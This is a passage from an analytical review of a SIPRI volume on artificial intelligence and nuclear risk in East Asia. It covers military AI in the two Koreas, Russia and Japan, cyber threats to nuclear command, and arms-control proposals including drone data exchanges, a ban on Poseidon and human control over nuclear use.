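A drone that stays overhead could follow a mobile launcher between satellite pictures and guide a conventional missile to it. North Korea would then have more reason to fire its missiles early. South Korea could therefore make a nuclear crisis more dangerous even though it has no nuclear weapons. Su says the danger depends on how well the unit performs. Its drones would have to survive North Korean air defences and find launchers hidden in mountains and tunnels. She adds that better surveillance of that terrain could also prevent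 miscalculation in a conflict.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) makes the same argument in general terms. AI can give states without nuclear weapons new ways to disrupt an opponent's forces, and nuclear-armed states have begun to account for such threats in their doctrines.

Hwang expected South Korea's strength in information technology to help it catch up soon, and this forecast has held up better than his description of the country as lagging. In a policy brief listed on the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Artificial Intelligence* page, Suon Choi argues that South Korea is rapidly integrating AI into its armed forces and that this is transforming the strategic situation on the peninsula.

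### North Korea

North Korea's published research was mostly civilian. Hwang listed a program that plays the board game go, a speech-recognition system called Ryongnamsan 5.1 from Kim Il Sung University, and software that recognises faces and fingerprints. In 2016 the university's journal published a paper on recognising speech with a deep belief network, a neural network with several layers. Hwang considered the work imitative because it drew heavily on earlier research by Geoffrey Hinton in Canada. Hinton and his colleagues had published their fast method for training such networks a decade earlier, in 2006.

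Other papers from the university had clearer military uses. Su describes a 2018 paper on detecting intruders in computer networks, and research on robots that use neural networks to move around by themselves. Another paper covered combining a camera and a laser sensor so that a robot could measure distances and recognise obstacles. She suggests that North Korea could use such methods to improve its drones.

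Nobody outside North Korea knew how many drones it had. A 2016 report for the UN Security Council estimated 300, while South Korean experts estimated 1,000. Neither estimate shows how many could fly without a pilot's guidance, which matters more for judging the country's AI. Some were only a metre long and hard for radar to detect, but one that South Korea found in 2017 had no system for landing by itself.

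Su thought North Korea was unlikely to deliver a nuclear weapon by drone in the near future, because sanctions made parts and technology hard to import. She concluded that technical constraints still limited AI's effect on nuclear risk in both Koreas, but she did not rule out sudden progress. In March 2025 North Korean state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. The report is evidence of his interest, but it is weak evidence of how well the drones work because it comes from his own government.

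### Cyberattacks and nuclear command

North Korea's hackers were a more immediate concern. The volume's two accounts of how AI affects deterrence in cyberspace lead to different conclusions about these hackers.

Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, thought machine learning had an ambiguous effect on deterring cyberattacks. It can help defenders recognise new attacks that resemble old ones, so attackers have to work harder. It can also help identify an attacker, for example by matching pieces of code to earlier malicious software. This strengthens deterrence because a country must know who attacked it before it can retaliate. But attackers can "poison" a defensive program by planting misleading examples in the data it learns from.

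AI could also let small groups carry out cyberattacks that once required a state. Few countries have the skill for a very sophisticated attack, which helps investigators narrow down the suspects. Liu's example is Stuxnet, the malicious program used against Iranian nuclear facilities. If software can find the weaknesses and plan the operation, investigators can no longer infer from an attack's sophistication that a government was responsible.

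Li was more confident, and thought AI suited defence better than attack because defence means processing a lot of data quickly, while complex attacks depend on human planning. He based his rule that parity in AI stabilises cyberspace, while a monopoly does not, on this view. Liu's argument undermines this reasoning, because AI may also automate the planning of attacks, and parity between two governments does little to deter a small group that neither controls.

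Su suggests that North Korea could use AI to find unknown weaknesses in American and South Korean computers and compromise the systems that control American nuclear weapons. The American promise to defend South Korea might then no longer deter North Korea, which could hope to block or delay retaliation. Meanwhile, Americans had discussed cyberattacks to disable North Korean missiles before launch.

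Li's rule works badly here. If only the United States had strong AI, North Korea would fear losing its missiles to a cyberattack, as he would predict. But if each side could disable the other's nuclear forces, both would have a reason to attack first. Equality stabilises only if both sides can still retaliate after an attack, and an attack on command systems could prevent that.

Liu's account fits better. Few countries could break into a nuclear command system today, so the United States would have few suspects and North Korea would have reason to fear punishment. As AI makes the necessary skill more common, the United States would have more suspects and might fail to identify the culprit or blame the wrong country.

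Su does not show that North Korea can do any of this. The incidents she cites, the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, affected ordinary computer networks, and a nuclear command system should be much harder to enter.

### Russia

Kashin attributes Russia's interest in AI to its shortage of money. In 2018, Russia's economy, adjusted for price differences, was less than a sixth the size of that of China, its main rival in arms sales. Russia therefore had to concentrate on a few fields where it could hope for a breakthrough and give the rest less attention. AI was one of the chosen fields, although Russia still had no comprehensive national programme for it.

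Kashin's clearest nuclear example is Nerekhta, a small robotic vehicle that protects nuclear missiles from saboteurs. He writes that the Strategic Rocket Force, which operates Russia's land-based missiles, had already put it into service. The news report he cites describes it guarding mobile missiles during a 2016 exercise, which is weaker evidence of service than routine use would be. If such a robot works, it should help stability, because it makes a country's missiles harder to destroy and doesn't threaten any other country's missiles.

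Russia's Uran-9, an unmanned light tank with a 30-millimetre gun and anti-tank missiles, proved hard to use in combat. Its remote operators could not see enough of what was happening around it, and it had trouble working with other units. Russia adopted it for mass production anyway, but analysts expected it to do only special tasks such as scouting fortified positions. Kashin reports that Russia hoped to solve such problems by making its vehicles more autonomous. They would then need less supervision, but their errors would be harder to catch.

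Kashin listed too many projects to fit his idea of a few priorities. They included electronic warfare, satellite images, combat aircraft and the Poseidon underwater vehicle, and he expected AI to bring major advances in everything from combat to medical services. He also gave no separate figure for military spending on AI. The $32.7 billion he cited for 2019–24 was for a programme to modernise the whole economy.

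His remark about the lack of a national programme became outdated almost at once, when Putin approved a national AI strategy in October 2019, the month the volume appeared.

### Japan

Arie said almost nothing about Japan's own forces, but divided the possible uses of AI into four groups: nuclear weapons themselves, reconnaissance against an enemy's nuclear forces, command and control, and conventional weapons that affect the nuclear balance. A later SIPRI paper uses nearly the same categories and adds that experts still debate how far armed forces will adopt AI.

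AI in missile defence could help Japan intercept North Korean missiles, but China and Russia might fear that the same system would stop their own retaliation, and they might build more weapons in response. Arie therefore wanted the three large nuclear powers to agree on ways to build confidence about AI in missile defence. He also wanted Japanese and South Korean experts to help develop scenarios in which AI could cause a nuclear crisis.

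His claim that AI could weaken American protection of Japan needs more argument than he gives it. Errors or hacking in command systems could make the United States a less reliable protector, but better reconnaissance could have the opposite effect. If the United States could find and destroy more of an enemy's missiles, it would risk less by defending Japan, and its promise to do so would be easier to believe. So the capability that Li feared as a threat to China might reassure Japan, at least until China responded by building more missiles or putting them on higher alert.

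Saalman called for more research on Japan's own military AI, and some now exists. A policy brief by Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi, listed by APLN, examines how AI is shaping Japan's defence planning and how its Self-Defense Forces are using the technology.

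## What limits did the authors propose, and what came of them?

Most of the volume's authors wanted some limit on military AI, but few expected a treaty soon. Nishida Michiru, the Japanese diplomat who wrote the chapter on arms control, explained why a treaty would be difficult. His reasons are useful for judging the other proposals.

### Nishida's test

Nishida sets four conditions for successful arms control. An agreement must bring a real gain in strategic stability. The parties must be able to define the controlled object clearly enough to tell it apart from what remains legal, and they must be able to verify compliance. The object should also have few civilian or non-nuclear uses. He says nuclear arms control began with missiles and launchers because they were easier to verify than warheads.

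Machine learning fails most of this test. A program that finds lorries in satellite pictures can also find missile launchers. An inspector who examined a weapon's software could not know what the weapon ran before the visit or would run afterwards, because the owner could replace the software. Machine learning also spreads quickly, so autonomous weapons will probably reach more countries than the five that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers.

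Nishida considered rules about behaviour as well as limits on weapons. His examples were the Soviet–American hotline of 1963 and the two countries' 1971 agreement to announce missile launches in advance. He thought such rules could cover almost any use of AI in or against nuclear forces. Limits on numbers would help less, because a few systems could cause either of the main dangers, an accidental launch or a surprise attack on nuclear command.

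He placed six uses of AI on a spectrum from offence to defence and suggested measures for each:

| Use of AI, from most offensive to most defensive | Nishida's concern or hope | Measure he considered |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons that select targets themselves | Accidental or unauthorised use | A promise of meaningful human control, perhaps not legally binding |
| Conventional autonomous weapons that attack nuclear forces or their command | A strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | A ban on deploying them within a set distance of mobile launchers |
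| Reconnaissance of an opponent's nuclear forces | Stabilising alone, destabilising when combined with fast, precise weapons | A limit on the number of those weapons |
| Missile defence | An opponent doubts that it could retaliate | Visits by foreign officials |
| Early warning | Fewer launches based on mistakes | Encouragement, and sharing the software with opponents |
| Advice to leaders | Fewer mistakes, unless someone hacks the system | A promise not to attack or hack it |

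Nishida favoured the defensive uses because they could make a mistaken launch less likely, so governments could encourage them instead of trying to ban them. But they can still be dangerous, since a country that trusts its warning system more may be readier to launch on warning. Sharing the software, an idea Nishida took from Geist and Lohn's RAND paper, could reassure an opponent, but the opponent could also study the software to find an attack that it would miss.

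The distance rule has a similar problem. If drones flying at 150 kilometres an hour had to stay 300 kilometres from a launcher, its crew would have two hours to move after the drones broke the rule. But the other side cannot keep its drones that far away without knowing roughly where the launcher is, which its owner wants to keep secret. The two sides could instead agree on large regions closed to drones, which would reveal less.

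Nishida raised objections to his own ideas. An opponent's autonomous system might not react sensibly to a notification, and leaders might have no time to use a hotline. He thought visits were more practical because they don't require the certainty of a formal inspection, but they build trust slowly and the technology was advancing quickly.

### Declarations and data exchanges

Vadim Kozyulin was also cautious about a treaty. He thought a political declaration on autonomous weapons might be the easiest first step and could prepare the way for verification and binding obligations. A code of conduct could list permitted and forbidden activities. His suggested models were British doctrine on unmanned aircraft, the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, and the *Tallinn Manual*, a legal study of cyberwarfare.

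Kozyulin discussed banning autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. He wrote that a ban on their development, testing, transfer and use would need complex organisational and technical solutions, which seemed "distant possibilities". Political support has since become broad, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a news item from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for new international law on these weapons. But a General Assembly resolution is not legally binding, and it does not solve the technical problem Kozyulin described.

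His most practical proposal was to add armed drones to the Vienna Document, a 2011 agreement under which countries in Europe and Central Asia exchange data on major weapons such as combat aircraft and helicopters. The parties already visit one another's airbases, show one another new types of equipment and announce some military activities in advance, and they could extend these practices to drones. He suggested a similar arrangement for East Asia when political conditions allowed.

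This proposal meets Nishida's test better than most. Inspectors can see and count armed drones, and because Kozyulin included both remotely operated and autonomous ones, nobody would have to examine the software to decide which to report. The data would therefore not show how much a drone could do without its operator.

Kozyulin also wanted to revisit the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, and extend it to armed drones, autonomous ground vehicles and hypersonic missiles. He was waiting for better political conditions, but they got worse. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and withdrew from the treaty in November 2023.

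### China and the United States

Li Xiang wanted China and the United States to exchange information about how they planned to develop and use AI in strategic weapons. He also wanted both to accept that they were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, so that the United States would not use better reconnaissance to strike first in a crisis. He doubted that this would happen soon, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review was hostile to China and Russia.

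Li called for openness but also advised the weaker country to use AI to hide its missiles and make its submarines quieter. A government that asks its rival for openness is less convincing if it is also investing in deception, but openness and concealment are compatible if the countries share their plans and policies but not the locations of their weapons. Hiding missiles also helps preserve the vulnerability that Li wanted the United States to accept.

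Li proposed setting technical standards for autonomous weapons, such as accuracy in recognising targets, and restricting weapons that failed to meet them. This would favour countries with advanced AI, because their weapons would be more likely to pass.

Saalman's closing chapter collects suggestions from the workshops. Technology experts in Beijing proposed designing military systems so that no part could exceed its own level of authority. A program that tracks missiles, for example, could not order a launch. Other participants recommended that the United States hold separate crisis exercises with Russia and China, or that government experts hold technical talks at the United Nations. Chinese participants also suggested the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the BRICS group as forums, but Americans doubted that these bodies could get beyond their political agendas.

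Saalman proposed a matrix comparing what each East Asian country fears, who its allies are and what AI-related weapons it is building. She suggested American low-yield missiles, China's DF-ZF glide vehicle and Russia's Poseidon as test cases for both AI and confidence-building. The matrix would help negotiators understand one another but would not restrict anything. She also reported the American objection that older treaties relied on limits to development and testing. Participants thought such limits impossible for AI because countries were acquiring it so fast.

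### Poseidon

Poseidon is the only weapon the volume examines in detail as a candidate for a ban. It is an unmanned underwater vehicle about 24 metres long that carries a nuclear warhead and is powered by a nuclear reactor. Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun, the volume's two nuclear engineers, gave its range as 10,000 kilometres, its speed as 185 kilometres an hour and its explosive power as up to 2 megatons. These figures came largely from press reports, so they are uncertain.

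Hwang and Kim argued that Poseidon would contaminate its target for much longer than an ordinary nuclear weapon. Its reactor and warhead share a single hull, so they expected the explosion to destroy the reactor and scatter its contents. A running reactor builds up elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium, some of which remain radioactive for tens of thousands of years.

They estimated the scale by comparing energy, because the amount of waste from splitting atoms rises with the energy released. An American W87 warhead of 300 kilotons releases about 1,300 terajoules, and they wrote that a small reactor with an electrical output of 10 megawatts would release about as much in a year. This is roughly right if they were counting heat. Such a reactor would produce about 315 terajoules of electricity in a year, and about 1,260 terajoules of heat if it converted a quarter of its heat into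 electricity. They concluded that the reactor's radioactivity would last about 1,000 times longer than the warhead's, for more than 100,000 years.

Hwang and Kim's weakest assumption is that the reactor would run for a full year. At 185 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would travel 10,000 kilometres in 54 hours. The reactor they describe would release about 8 terajoules in that time, less than 1% of their figure. A reactor powerful enough to reach that speed might release more, and a vehicle that patrolled for months would also build up more waste. Hwang and Kim acknowledged that they did not know the reactor's power or how long it would run.

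The 100,000-year figure is also a poor measure of the danger to people, which depends on how much material escapes and where it settles. Atom for atom, a slowly decaying element gives off less radiation each year than a fast-decaying one. Blowing up a reactor would certainly add long-lived contamination, but the estimate doesn't show how much more harm this would cause than a very large nuclear explosion alone.

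Some of their other arguments don't depend on this calculation. Poseidon's reactor has no crew to repair it, so corrosion or vibration could cause a leak in peacetime. Other countries might respond to Poseidon by making radiological weapons from spent reactor fuel. The weapon would also be hard to control once it had left its submarine.

Hwang and Kim called for an NPT resolution against such weapons and an international ban on removing humans from control. They also wanted governments to enforce the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires countries to report reactor accidents that could affect their neighbours. Enforcement is the easiest of the three proposals because the convention already exists.

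Their argument that Poseidon violates Article VI of the NPT is less convincing. That article commits countries to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it does not prohibit any particular weapon. Russia also sees Poseidon as a way to guarantee retaliation despite American missile defences, and it could block a resolution because NPT conferences decide by consensus.

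In her introduction, Saalman described the proposal as one for the preparatory committee of the NPT's 2020 review conference. That committee had held its last session in May 2019, five months before the volume appeared. The pandemic delayed the conference until August 2022, and it ended without an agreed final document because Russia objected to the text.

The project's own researchers were sceptical of this route. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) warned that NPT meetings already cover many subjects and that the diplomats who attend might lack technical expertise. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) still listed Poseidon as a concern and suggested an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as a near-term goal. They wanted the ban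 to cover all dual-capable weapons, so that no country could avoid it by calling a nuclear weapon conventional.

Russia meanwhile continued to develop Poseidon. On 29 October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had launched one from a submarine and started its reactor for the first time.

### SIPRI's recommendations in 2020

In the project's final report, published in June 2020, Boulanin and colleagues recommended that governments agree on what the risks are, publish more about their military AI, work together on making AI safe, and then discuss limits on its use in nuclear forces. Workshop participants generally thought a new treaty was premature, but all were uncomfortable with the possibility of a fully automated system for launching nuclear weapons. Boulanin and colleagues thought governments might agree to prohibit such a system.

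A ban would again be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to read the code of a nuclear command system, and no nuclear power is likely to let them. The researchers suggested a ban without inspections, like the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. It would set a clear rule, but countries could not easily tell whether others were breaking it.

Much of their advice concerned steps a government could take alone. It could keep warning systems separate from launch systems, with people as the only link between them, and keep machine learning out of nuclear command until engineers can test it reliably. It could also check each warning with different sensors and with programs trained on different data.

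To illustrate this last step with invented numbers, suppose that two programs each raise a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 periods and each detect 99% of real attacks. If their errors are independent and the military acts only when both agree, false alarms fall to 1 in a million periods, but the share of attacks detected also falls, to about 98%. A country that fears missing an attack, as Saalman believed China does, might reject this trade-off. False alarms would also fall by less if both programs had the same weakness.

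In the final report, Boulanin and colleagues cite Nishida's chapter from the East Asian volume when they discuss a binding treaty, and Kozyulin when they discuss a declaration or code of conduct. Saalman and Su Fei worked on both publications. These links show that the ideas reached SIPRI's later work, but not that they reached a government.

### Human control over nuclear use

The proposal that governments have come closest to adopting is Li's, that humans should keep ultimate control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American president, Joe Biden, and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully. Su and colleagues describe how far other nuclear-armed states had gone by October 2025:

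| Country | Position on human control |
|---|---|
| United States | Its 2022 nuclear policy keeps a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions |
| France and Britain | Submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices with the United States in 2022, and endorsed human control at an international summit on military AI in 2024 |
| China | Xi's joint affirmation with Biden |
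| Pakistan | Endorsed the same 2024 summit document |
| Russia | No clear official position, but the commander of its missile forces called replacing humans in the decision "currently impractical" |
| India, Israel and North Korea | No clear official position |

The Biden–Xi statement resembles Li's proposal and is the kind of political declaration Kozyulin preferred, but there is no evidence that it came from the volume. The idea was already common among officials, and Li himself quoted General John Hyten, who argued in 2018, as head of US Strategic Command, that humans must make the decision. The statement did much less than Li wanted, since it created no regular exchange of information and did not commit the United States to accept mutual vulnerability.

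The Biden–Xi statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. Biden left office two months later, so its value in 2026 depends on whether Xi and Biden's successor choose to follow it. Su and colleagues warned that nuclear-armed states might change their positions to make decisions faster. They also noted that the five NPT nuclear powers broadly accepted the principle but had made no formal joint declaration on it.

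Boulanin and colleagues had judged that the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, was the only UN forum likely to produce a result. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Like the resolutions on autonomous weapons, it is not binding but can influence what governments consider acceptable.

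A larger difficulty is that governments have agreed on human control but have not settled what it means. Su and colleagues found that countries had not specified which actions a person must perform. Suppose that one program detects a missile launch, another judges it to be an attack, and a third offers the president three responses, from which the president chooses one. If human control means only that a person makes the final choice, this arrangement satisfies it. The American wording also requires people to take part in the steps that critically inform the choice, so the arrangement might not meet that requirement.

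A president who is under time pressure and trusts the programs too much could also have full authority but exercise little judgement. A useful definition would therefore have to cover who gives the order, what the president can check, and how long the check takes.

Governments also disagree about control of conventional weapons. The US Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a looser standard than it sets for nuclear weapons. Russia rejects international discussion of "meaningful" control and of how much humans should be involved.

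Some countries without nuclear weapons object to the principle itself. Their officials worry that a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons implies that a human decision to use them would be legitimate. Because of such objections, the United States left the sentence on nuclear weapons out of the version of its 2023 declaration on military AI that it asked other countries to support.

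Su and colleagues suggested several rules that closely resemble Nishida's, though they did not cite Nishida for them. They proposed hotlines for incidents involving AI and rules of conduct for autonomous craft at sea, modelled partly on a 1972 Soviet–American agreement to prevent naval incidents. These rules would be easier to verify than a promise about software, because a navy can see how close a foreign drone comes to its submarine tender or surface ship. Violations would be much harder to detect under water, where the most dangerous encounters could happen.
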